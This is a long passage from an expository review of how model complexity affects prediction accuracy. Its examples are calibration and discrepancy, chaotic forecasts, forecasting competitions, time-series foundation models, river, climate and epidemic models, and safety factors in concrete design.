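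The three cases show that the range of outputs widened, but not that the error grew, because none of them compares a prediction with an outcome. A model can have a narrow range because its builder has left something out or fixed an uncertain quantity at one value. Suppose a modeller knows the strength and stiffness of the plastic in the ruler from the beginning to within 10 per cent, and the ruler's thickness to within 5 per cent (as standard deviations). The model in which the ruler can't bend predicts 3,600 newtons, give or take 11 per cent. Euler's formula predicts 6.6 newtons, give or take 18 per cent, because it contains the cube of the thickness. Euler's formula is right despite its wider relative range, and the other model's prediction is more than 500 times too high.

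The irrigation case supports the same point, because someone who used only one equation would get a narrower range only by ignoring a real disagreement about which equation is right. Puy and colleagues say this overlooks an important source of uncertainty, and they describe their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful". Their most useful warning is about models so large that each run takes days. Nobody can run such a model often enough to find the true spread of its results, so it may look precise only because nobody has measured its uncertainty.

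### Many models that fit the same data

Calibration often narrows the range less than modellers expect, because very different parameter values can fit the data equally well. Hydrologists call this *equifinality*. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation*, suggest that it may be endemic to models of complicated natural systems, and that it affects the choice of equations as well as parameters. The aquifer between two rivers and the three calibrations of the Berkeley beam were small examples of equifinality.

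An epidemic gives a clear example with numbers. In the basic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, each infected person infects *β* others a day at the start, and a fraction *γ* of the infected recover each day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

exp[(*β* − *γ*)*t*]

The early data therefore reveal only the difference between *β* and *γ*. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, depends on their ratio:

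*z* = 1 − exp(−*zβ*/*γ*)

| *β* | *γ* | Average time infectious | Early doubling time | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | 7 days | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 days | 7 days | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 days | 7 days | 31% |

All three versions of the model fit the first weeks equally well. A separate study of how long people stay infectious would help tell them apart, but counting infections more carefully in those weeks would not. Adding age groups or hospitals to the model makes the versions even harder to tell apart if the early counts are still the only data, because the model then has more ways to produce the same curve.

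Beven (2005) argues that modellers should stop looking for one best model and take more seriously the possibility that many are acceptable. Beven recommends Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), which runs a model with very many random parameter sets and keeps all those that fit acceptably. The prediction combines the retained sets, usually giving more weight to those that fit better. In the epidemic example, the forecast should be a range, from about 31 to 80 per cent. The modeller still has to decide what counts as an acceptable fit, and a stricter rule gives a narrower range. The range also covers only the models the modeller tried. If they all lack the same mechanism, they can all be wrong in the same direction.

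### The error that calibration can't remove

*Model discrepancy* is the error that remains when a model runs with its best possible parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave it a separate term in the calibration:

*z* = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *e*

Here *z* is an observation made under conditions *x*, *η* is the model's output with parameters *θ*, *δ* is the discrepancy and *e* is measurement error. Ordinary calibration leaves out *δ*, and so assumes that the model would be perfect with the right parameters.

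Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed the consequences with an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort, *x*, into work. The model says that work equals *βx*, where *β* is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more at higher effort:

work = 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*)

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the efficiency that ordinary calibration finds, with its standard deviation:

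| Range of effort in the data | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 to 2** | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| **0.1 to 4** | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| **2 to 6** | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the estimate is three standard deviations from the true value of 0.65 with 11 observations and more than six with 91, so more data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong number. The table also suggests that the model is wrong, because the estimated efficiency changes with the range of effort tested, and a real efficiency would not.

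The calibrated efficiency of 0.565 is wrong, but it improves predictions near the data because it partly accounts for friction. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.4 with the calibrated efficiency and 3.9 with the true efficiency. Far from the data, this correction is no longer enough. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work and the calibrated model predicts 11.3.

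In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools along with it. Here the model goes wrong much sooner. It was fitted to 91 observations up to time 1 and predicted that the temperature would peak at time 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.47, but the real peak came at 2.24.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's remedy is to estimate the shape of *δ* from the data. They represent it with a *Gaussian process*, which assigns probabilities to possible curves and usually favours smooth ones. With this term, the simple machine's model makes good predictions within the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. The estimate of the efficiency becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses 0.65. Extrapolation also remains unreliable, because observations up to an effort of 4 contain no information about the discrepancy at 20.

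More observations can't solve this, because the data determine only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. Whether an analyst assumes an efficiency of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, some discrepancy curve *δ* will exactly make up the difference between the model and the real machine. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they built in realistic knowledge that the discrepancy is zero and flat at zero effort, then falls as effort grows. This roughly describes friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) confirms that the approach works well on the simple machine, but notes that such precise knowledge is hard to get.

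A discrepancy term therefore adds detail without adding a mechanism. It reduces the error where there are data to fit it to. A term for friction would need only one more parameter and would also work at an effort of 20.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern instead of scattering randomly. The simple machine's errors form such a pattern, with the calibrated line too low at moderate effort and too high near 4. But O'Hagan notes that even in this tiny model, it takes a lot of data to see any curvature. If a small data set shows no pattern, that is weak evidence that nothing is missing from the model.

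### Can a tiny structural error ruin a forecast?

In the cases so far, a small fault in a model has caused a small error near the data and a larger one far from it. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of his Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) make the much stronger claim that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's equations can compromise its probability forecasts.

Their example is a pond full of fish. The density *ρ* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the pond is full. The forecaster's model gives next week's density as

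4*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)

The true rule is

4*ρ*(1 − *ρ*) · [0.9 + 0.08(1 + *ρ* − *ρ*²)]

The model and the real pond never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. From a density of 0.85, for example, the model goes to 0.510 and the pond to 0.505. But the system is chaotic, and small differences roughly double each week on average. At that rate, a gap of 0.005 grows to 0.64, most of the possible range, in seven more weeks.

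Forecasters commonly deal with chaos by starting the model from many slightly different states and reporting the spread of results as probabilities. This works for the pond if the equation is exactly right. Frigg and colleagues ran both equations from the same 1,024 starting states. The two spreads overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight, so the model gave high probabilities to densities that didn't occur. They repeated this with 2,048 different sets of starting states. After eight weeks, the model's probabilities were about right for only a quarter of the sets and seriously misleading for almost half.

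Even the four-week forecasts were too inaccurate for setting betting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to take bets on the pond. Nine gamblers followed simple fixed rules and knew no more than the casino. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their original money. When the casino started with a million pounds, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted more than 40. Odds magnify errors in small probabilities. If the model gives an event a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the real chance is 1 in 50, a gambler who keeps betting on it gets back 20 times the stake on average.

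Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone using a nonlinear model for quantitative prediction must first argue that it is *structurally stable*, meaning roughly that a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only a little. They cited mathematical results suggesting that many systems are not stable in this sense, but admitted that they had only a plausibility argument linking those results to bad forecasts.

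In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg dispute that step. A system fails the mathematical test if even one nearby model behaves in a qualitatively different way, and the test doesn't measure how many nearby models do so or how large the resulting errors are. The solar system is not stable by this standard either, yet astronomers predict it very well. The usual test also requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, so it doesn't apply to the pond equation, in which densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. If the definition is widened to include such equations, simple tripling fails too, so the failure doesn't depend on nonlinearity.

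Nabergall and colleagues also dispute that the two pond equations are close. Comparing models by their largest difference after one step is too lenient, because a modeller can add a little of any function to an equation and still pass. Some models that count as near the pond equation will then make badly wrong predictions, while others will stay close to it forever. The example doesn't show which kind scientists usually build. Nabergall and colleagues add that the difference between the equations becomes large for values outside the range from 0 to 1, but this is less convincing, since a pond can't contain a negative number of fish.

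The pond example refutes the general rule that a model close to the truth gives probabilities close to the truth. It doesn't show how often the rule fails, so it doesn't justify distrusting every nonlinear model. Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors sometimes dominate, and they want scientists to examine the evidence case by case. Most of their examples involve a particular missing process. Without viscosity (the internal friction of air), a model of flight can't explain how wings produce lift. A model that left out the chemical reactions on polar clouds would not have produced the ozone hole, whatever its starting conditions.

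Such evidence is easier to get for some forecasts than others. The casino's owner would have noticed the losses within a few rounds, and a weather service can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but a forecast for 2080 can't be checked this way. Accuracy also depends on the kind of prediction. In the pond, the two spreads became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, when both had settled into the system's long-run pattern. The rocking structures were also predictable only in their statistics. Frigg and colleagues warn that this recovery can't be expected in general, especially in a system that is changing, such as the climate.

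They also found that limiting payouts partly solved the problem. When the casino paid at most 20 times the stake, however low the model's probability for an event, only two gamblers still won, and with a limit of 10 only one did. The limit reduces the casino's losses when an event happens that was wrongly given almost no probability in the model.

### When detail pays

Ecologists have proposed that the best models have an intermediate level of complexity. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) recommends this level and calls it the *Medawar zone*, after the biologist Peter Medawar, who had argued that scientists gain most from problems of medium difficulty. *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with two curves. As a model becomes more complex, it becomes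 more realistic but also harder to test, understand and supply with data, so its usefulness first rises and then falls.

The curves are sketches without units, so they don't show where the peak is. The invented beam models suggest that its position depends on the quality of the data, since the simple model with the key mechanism was best with poor data and the detailed model was best with good data. The curves are also drawn on the assumption that added complexity brings realism, but the ruler model with thousands of cells that moved only lengthwise was no more realistic for having them.

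Grimm and colleagues offer a more practical method for finding the right level of detail, *pattern-oriented modelling*. The modeller collects several patterns observed in the real system, preferably at different scales, and keeps a model structure only if it reproduces all of them. A model with the wrong mechanism can easily match one pattern, so requiring several reduces equifinality by ruling out many such models. The best test of the resulting model is a pattern that nobody used to build it. Wang and colleagues cite a model of natural beech forests which predicted that neighbouring trees in the canopy differ in age by 60 years on average, and surveys made decades earlier confirmed this.

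Added detail is most likely to improve accuracy when it represents something that affects the outcome under the conditions of use, and when modellers can measure its parameters separately instead of tuning them to the same few data. It does less harm when errors in different parts of the model add up and partly cancel than when they multiply. Detail is also worth adding when a decision depends on a question the simple model can't answer, such as which of several vaccination strategies works best. Modellers can check each addition by comparing the old and new versions on outcomes they didn't use to develop either one.

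That check can miss mechanisms that matter only when conditions change. *Simple models of complex systems*, an abstract from an ecology conference, points out that when an ecosystem shifts to a new state, new mechanisms take control, and a model that contains only the processes important in the old state will probably lack them. A modeller who expects conditions to change may therefore have good reason to include a mechanism that doesn't improve predictions of past data, although including every conceivable mechanism isn't feasible. The size term in the Canadian formula is one such mechanism for anyone who has tested only shallow beams.

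## Simple and complex models compared in forecasting, hydrology, climate and epidemics

Laboratories rarely test very large beams to failure, but new sales figures, river levels and case counts arrive every day or week, so researchers in these fields can compare simple and complex models on hundreds or thousands of outcomes at once. Their results still conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by "complex".

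### A review that favours simplicity

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers on subjects such as sales, elections and the economy. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complexity raised the error by 27 per cent on average.

They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. This changes what some of the comparisons mean. One of their simple methods predicts American presidential elections by adding up 27 variables with equal weights. The variables came from nine established regression models, and the method's error was 29 per cent lower than that of the best of them. If complexity means the amount of detail, this method was more complex than the models it beat, at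 least in number of variables. But equal weights leave nothing to tune, so the extra variables could reduce bias without adding much variance.

Another simple method is role-play. Green asked people to act out the parties in eight real conflicts and used their decisions as forecasts. These forecasts had 47 per cent less error than those of game theory experts. Role-play is easy to understand, but it also contains the mechanism that decides a conflict, because the parties react to each other. In a later study, people who thought hard about each party's role without interacting did little better than guessing, so the interaction seems to have mattered more than the simplicity.

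The choice of studies is also open to doubt. Green and Armstrong searched by keyword, followed up references and wrote to other researchers, and looked especially hard for evidence in favour of complexity. But they judged for themselves which method in each study was the simple one. They left out most of the further studies that colleagues suggested, typically because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. They describe their assessments as crude and don't claim the review is comprehensive.

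The average penalty is also a poor guide for someone choosing a method. Many of the comparisons set a few good simple methods against the average of many complex ones, including bad ones. In the first of the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, two simple methods had 34 per cent less error than the complex methods did on average. By the third, in 2000, the advantage had shrunk to about 1 per cent. Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learnt to enter simpler methods and dropped the complex ones that failed badly. A company choosing a method needs to know how well the best complex method performs, and the later contests are better evidence of that.

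### The later M competitions

The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 time series from many fields. Its winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that the winner was close to 10 per cent more accurate than the benchmark, an average of simple methods. All six entries that used machine learning alone were less accurate than the benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeats the last value, adjusted for the season. In the winning entry, smoothing handled the level and season of each series, so the network didn't have to learn the seasons and was used to learn what many series had in common.

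Of the 17 most accurate methods in M4, 12 were combinations of several forecasts. A short calculation shows why combining works. Suppose *n* forecasts have no bias, each has errors with variance *σ*², and any two have errors with correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

*σ*² · [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Averaging eight forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by 25 per cent. Averaging 100 reduces it by only 29 per cent, so most of the gain comes from the first few. If all the forecasts share a bias, averaging does not reduce it. A combined forecast has more parts than any of its members but less variance, so the number of parts alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

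M5 was a clearer victory for machine learning. Teams predicted 28 days of sales for Walmart, the American retailer, in 42,840 series ranging from single products in single shops to total sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (2020) that the winner, a South Korean undergraduate, had 22.4 per cent less error than the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. The winning entry used 220 models built from decision trees and averaged six of them for each series.

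The winner also used much more information than the benchmark. Its models learned from many products at once and used data on prices, promotions and special events. Exponential smoothing uses only the past sales of one series, so it can't account for an upcoming discount. When the organisers gave a version of exponential smoothing the promotions and events, its accuracy improved by 6 per cent. That improvement came from the added data alone, and part of the winner's lead must also have come from its extra data.

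The benefit was also uneven. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40 per cent for total sales, but by only 3 per cent for individual products, whose sales are erratic and often zero. Most complex entries did badly, and only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark. Another 257 had submitted a forecast that would have beaten it but chose a different one as their final entry. A flexible method gives its user many versions to choose from, and choosing well takes careful testing on held-out data. The winner tested each version on the last four 28-day periods and checked both its average error and how much its errors varied.

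More complex methods help less when the data contain little that is predictable. In the sixth competition, on the returns of shares and investment funds, only 38 of 163 teams forecast better than a simple benchmark, and only three did so in all 12 months, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

### Forecasting models with millions of parameters

The newest forecasting models are foundation models, large neural networks that learn from huge collections of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. The best of them seem far ahead on the public benchmark GIFT-Eval. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives scores from July 2026, where lower is better and repeating last season's values scores 1. Automatic ARIMA, a widely used classical method, scored 0.912, and the foundation model Chronos-2 scored 0.485. *Beyond Static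 Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a newer model, Google's TimesFM-3, had short-range errors 30 to 49 per cent lower than those from repeating last season's values.

These scores may overstate the foundation models' accuracy, because some of the test series may have been in their training data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, cite a count in which only about 6 per cent of 401 test datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. They avoided the problem by testing 12-step forecasts on 7,200 new series generated from nine known rules. TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, was the most accurate in 16 of 36 scenarios, and classical methods were the most accurate in the other 20.

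A correct mechanism helps only when there is enough data to identify it. In one scenario, the researchers generated monthly data from a seasonal exponential smoothing rule and gave the forecasting methods only two years of it. A program that searches all the exponential smoothing models, including the true one, never selected a seasonal model from so little data, and its error was 2.7 times that of repeating last year's values. TimesFM-3, which was trained on other series, did about as well as repeating last year's values, so such training can partly make up for a shortage of data. With four or more years of data from another seasonal rule, automatic ARIMA, whose search included that rule, was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3.

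TimesFM-3 also made an error that a forecaster who knew the mechanism would have avoided. In one test, a series grew along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200. The model predicted it would fall to 128 over the next 48 steps, and two other foundation models also predicted a decline.

Ebrahim and colleagues then tested forecasts of 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, showed no advantage over automatic ARIMA. Its average error was 0.61 on a standard scale, compared with 0.54 for ARIMA, a difference that could easily be chance. TimesFM-3's lead on GIFT-Eval may still be real for other kinds of data, since that benchmark covers 97 tasks and scores the whole range of a forecast instead of a single value.

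### Rivers

Hydrologists often describe a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, as a few connected tanks. Rain fills the tanks and they drain into the river. The modeller tunes their sizes and rates of outflow to measured river flows. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(*o* − *p*)² / Σ(*o* − *ō*)²

where *o* is the observed flow on each day, *p* the predicted flow and *ō* the average observed flow. A perfect model scores 1. A model that is no better than predicting the average flow every day scores 0.

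Perrin, Michel and Andreassian (2001), in *Does a large number of parameters enhance model performance*, compared tank models on 429 catchments. Models with more parameters fitted the calibration data better but did no better on data kept back for testing. Later work on American rivers had similar results. Across 559 catchments, the accuracy of 36 tank models was unrelated to their number of parameters, even during calibration. Across 700 catchments, a comparison of five versions of one model, with 11 to 45 parameters, favoured a simpler version.

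The arrangement of the tanks seems to matter more than their number. *The influence of conceptual model structure on model performance*, a study of 237 French catchments, favours models with tanks side by side and an outflow that follows a power of the amount of stored water, *S*:

outflow = *k* · *S*ᵃ

Doubling the stored water doubles the drainage rate if the exponent *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2, so in the second case the same storm causes a much bigger flood when the ground is already wet. This one extra parameter adds a nonlinear mechanism. Placing tanks side by side lets some water reach the river quickly while the rest seeps out slowly. The models still did badly when the climate of the test period differed greatly from that of the calibration period.

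Neural networks have since beaten the tank models by a clear margin. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, trained a type of network with an internal memory on 531 American catchments. They tested it only on catchments that it had never seen, giving it the weather and a description of the land. They compared it with the Sacramento model, an established tank model that they calibrated separately on 15 years of flow from each river, and with the much more detailed National Water Model of the American government:

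| Model | Flow data from the test river | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural network** | None | 0.69 |
| **Sacramento model** | 15 years | 0.64 |
| **National Water Model** | Not calibrated separately for each river | 0.58 |

The network has far more parameters than the Sacramento model, but it was also trained on hundreds of rivers instead of one. Rivers in similar landscapes respond to rain in similar ways, and a model tuned to a single river can't use that similarity. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) made this point in the title of a later paper, *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. Data from other rivers are therefore the most likely reason the network succeeded, though its memory also lets it keep track of stored water and snow, much as the Sacramento model's tanks do.

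Hydrologists worried that a deep learning network would fail in floods larger than any it had seen. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They left extreme years out of the training data, and the network still predicted extreme floods better than the Sacramento model and the National Water Model did. They also built a version that had to conserve water, as real catchments do, but it was less accurate in extreme events than the ordinary network. Making a model obey a true physical law can worsen its predictions if the inputs are wrong. This may have happened here, because rain gauges miss some of the rain and a network that doesn't have to conserve water can compensate for that.

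### Climate

Climate projections take decades to test, but the early ones are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the observed warming within the uncertainties.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its user guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at the warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy that the Earth absorbs and the energy that it emits, in watts per square metre. They expressed it as the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled:

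implied response = *F* · Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the increase in forcing and *F* is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from an extra 2 watts per square metre, but the forcing rose by only 1.33 and the planet warmed by 0.6 °C. The projected warming was 50 per cent too high, but the implied response is 1.7 °C in both cases, so the model's physics was about right.

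This is roughly what happened to the middle scenario that the climatologist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated the warming by about half, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After the correction for emissions, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The correction is a fair way to judge the models, but it makes the forecasts look more useful than they were, since anyone planning in 1988 needed to know how much it would actually warm and couldn't know future emissions.

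About half of the projections dated from before 1988, when most modellers used a few equations for the Earth's heat balance or treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. At most three of the 17 failed after the correction, so most of these early ones passed. A simple model could predict the global average temperature well as long as it included the effect of greenhouse gases and roughly the right feedbacks. It could not usefully predict rainfall in a particular country, which is one reason modellers added detail.

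Some of that detail made simulations of global average temperature worse. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) compared the *climate sensitivity* of 27 then-new models, which is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Ten of the models exceeded 4.5 °C, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged in 2021 that the likely range was 2.5 to 4 °C. Many of these hot models also warmed faster than the real planet had in recent decades. The IPCC's main temperature projections therefore took into account how well the models matched past warming, instead of simply averaging them all.

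The main cause was the treatment of clouds outside the tropics. As the air warms, ice in these clouds turns into droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so slow the warming. Clouds that start with less ice slow the warming less. Many older models had too much ice in their clouds, and modellers corrected this using satellite data. The correction made the clouds more realistic but weakened their slowing effect, which may have hidden errors elsewhere in the older models.

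Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, traced the fault in one hot model, CESM2, by using it to simulate the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The model made the ice age far colder than the geological evidence allows. They found that this was partly because the model's detailed cloud scheme had an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals and used time steps that were too long. Removing the cap and shortening the steps lowered the model's climate sensitivity from more than 5 °C to about 4 °C. The corrected model still matched the warming of the twentieth century, a record that had not been enough to expose the fault.

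Testing models against recent warming requires the same care with inputs. Forster, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, estimate that human activity warmed the planet by 0.27 °C per decade between 2015 and 2024. They attribute this high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and to cleaner air, since some kinds of pollution reflect sunlight. A projection that assumed too much of this pollution would underestimate the warming even if its physics were right, and a model that tends to warm too much could look accurate with the same wrong input.

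### Epidemics

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, researchers ran a forecasting contest on simulated outbreaks, so that the true course would be known exactly (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*). A detailed simulation of individual people in Liberia produced four outbreaks with different control measures and different amounts of error in the reported data. Eight modelling approaches predicted, among other things, the number of new cases one to four weeks ahead.

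A model's complexity had no overall relation to its accuracy. The best single models for weekly cases had few parameters and used only a short, recent part of the outbreak, but a weighted average of all eight models did better than any one of them. Forecasts improved when the data were more accurate and plentiful, and every team did badly on the outbreak that combined weak control with very noisy reports. Simple models best predicted the next few weeks even though a detailed simulation had generated the outbreaks. Over such a short time, the recent trend already reflects most of the effect of individual contacts, but estimating the effect of closing schools would require a model that includes schools.

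The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger trial with real outcomes. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models that predicted deaths. About two-thirds were more accurate than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure. The most consistently accurate forecast was again a combination of the groups' models.

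COVID-19 cases were harder to predict than deaths, because deaths follow infections by several weeks and that delay gives forecasters some warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline overall, but they did worst when cases were changing quickly. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. New variants and changes in people's behaviour drive these rapid changes in cases. The models either lacked these mechanisms or had no timely data on them, and because they all shared this weakness, combining them couldn't correct it.

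### Simulated societies with known rules

Unlike these comparisons, which varied the complexity of the model, the Ground Truth programme varied the complexity of the system under study. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored the programme, in which four teams built simulated societies: a city, a system of financial governance, a population facing hurricanes and a geopolitical conflict. Other teams studied these societies without seeing their rules, requesting data and running experiments as social scientists do with real ones. They had to explain what caused what, predict outcomes and recommend policies. The organisers could then compare their answers with the rules.

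Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science*, report that the two main research teams found at most 27 per cent of the causal links in any society, and that at most 43 per cent of the links they proposed were real. Several measures of complexity were associated with better results, although Naugle and colleagues had expected more complex societies to be harder to understand and predict. One measure, based on how densely the causes were connected, statistically accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the success of predictions.

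The order of the rounds probably explains this, because the teams gained data and experience as the societies became more complex over the three rounds. The average share of acceptable predictions, across both teams and the three societies with usable results, was 21 per cent in the first round, 16 in the second and 43 in the third. The questions also changed between rounds, which makes the rise hard to interpret. To test the effect of complexity properly, the organisers would have had to give simple and complex societies to equally experienced teams in random order.

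A third team provided a better test of whether more data helps. It applied its methods to the data each of the other teams had collected, and then to everything the simulations had produced. With the full data, the share of variables it found rose to 74 per cent in the hurricane society, from 41 and 31 per cent with the other teams' data, but fell to 30 per cent in the financial society, from 33 and 42 per cent.

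The programme provides less evidence about whether understanding the mechanism improves predictions. The teams had found few of the causal links, and they told Naugle and colleagues that their prediction methods largely ignored what they had found. In one analysis, adding a team's score for identifying the right variables greatly improved a statistical model of how well its policies worked. But that analysis selected four factors from 22 to explain only 18 results, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns.

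## Conservative predictions and safety margins

Every model in these comparisons makes some errors, so people who rely on a prediction usually leave a safety margin. Engineers call a prediction conservative if it errs on the safe side. Some forecasters use the word differently, and the two meanings can require adjusting a prediction in opposite directions.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, call a forecast conservative if it agrees with accumulated knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. They gave up a narrower idea, that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, because the evidence sometimes supports a large change. Their example is a less-developed country that has just removed many barriers to trade and investment, where lowering the growth forecast would ignore what people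 know about such reforms.

Suppose a hospital's flu patients peaked at between 80 and 120 in each of the past ten winters, and a new, untested model predicts 150 for the coming one. A forecaster following the Golden Rule would lower the forecast towards 100, because an untested model shouldn't outweigh ten years of records. A manager who wants to be sure of having enough beds would prepare for more patients, perhaps 180. Both numbers can be sensible, since the first is how many patients to expect and the second is how many beds to keep ready. The manager still needs the forecast to know how large the safety margin is.

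Armstrong and colleagues derived 28 guidelines from their rule and found 105 papers with relevant experiments, of which 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised the error by more than two-fifths on average. These results are evidence about accuracy, but provide little evidence about safety. Support is also uneven, since seven guidelines have no evidence and half of the 20 with a measured effect rest on one paper each. Breaking the guidelines does not always lead to a bad forecast. Armstrong and colleagues criticize the IPCC's 2007 global warming forecasts for violating 72 of 89 forecasting principles, yet most of the early climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked agreed with the observed warming.

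### From bias and scatter to a margin

An engineer who has compared a model with many tests can turn its errors into a margin with one formula. Let *μ* be the mean ratio of observed to predicted strength and *V* its coefficient of variation. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution, the engineer divides each predicted strength by a *partial safety factor*:

*γ* = exp(*αβV*) / *μ*

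Dividing by *μ* corrects the bias, and the exponential allows for the scatter. The *reliability index*, *β*, sets how safe the structure has to be. European rules set *β* at 3.8 for an ordinary building over 50 years, a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The sensitivity factor, *α*, sets how much of *β* applies to this one source of error.

Cervenka and colleagues give these values for their program ATENA, from its comparison with 33 concrete members of known strength:

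| Type of failure | Mean ratio, *μ* | Coefficient of variation, *V* | Factor, *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bending** | 1.072 | 0.052 | 1.01 |
| **Shear** | 0.984 | 0.067 | 1.13 |
| **Punching** | 0.971 | 0.076 | 1.16 |
| **All** | 0.979 | 0.081 | 1.16 |

With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 3.8, the last row works out as

exp(0.4 × 3.8 × 0.081) / 0.979 = 1.131 / 0.979 = 1.16

A predicted strength of 1,000 kilonewtons therefore becomes 862 kilonewtons. Predicted bending strength needs almost no reduction because the program already underestimates it by about 7 per cent.

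The same *α* and *β* reproduce all four factors. *Nonlinear Numerical Analyses of Reinforced Concrete Structures* (Castaldo, Gino and Mancini, 2021) confirms the formula and the value of *β* but lists these factors under *α* = 0.32. That value would give 1.13 instead of 1.16 for all failures together, so the published factors appear to use *α* = 0.4.

The usual value of 0.32 is 0.4 times 0.8, the value for the dominant source of uncertainty. Sykora, Cervenka and Holicky explain in *Assessment of Model Uncertainties in the Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures* that designs can become overly conservative if engineers use 0.8 for both the materials and the model. Independent errors rarely all go the wrong way at once. If the materials and the model each have a scatter of *V*, their combined scatter is only about 1.41*V*, so the exponent should be 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 times *βV*. Using 0.8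 twice gives 1.6, while 0.8 + 0.32 gives 1.12, very close to 1.13.

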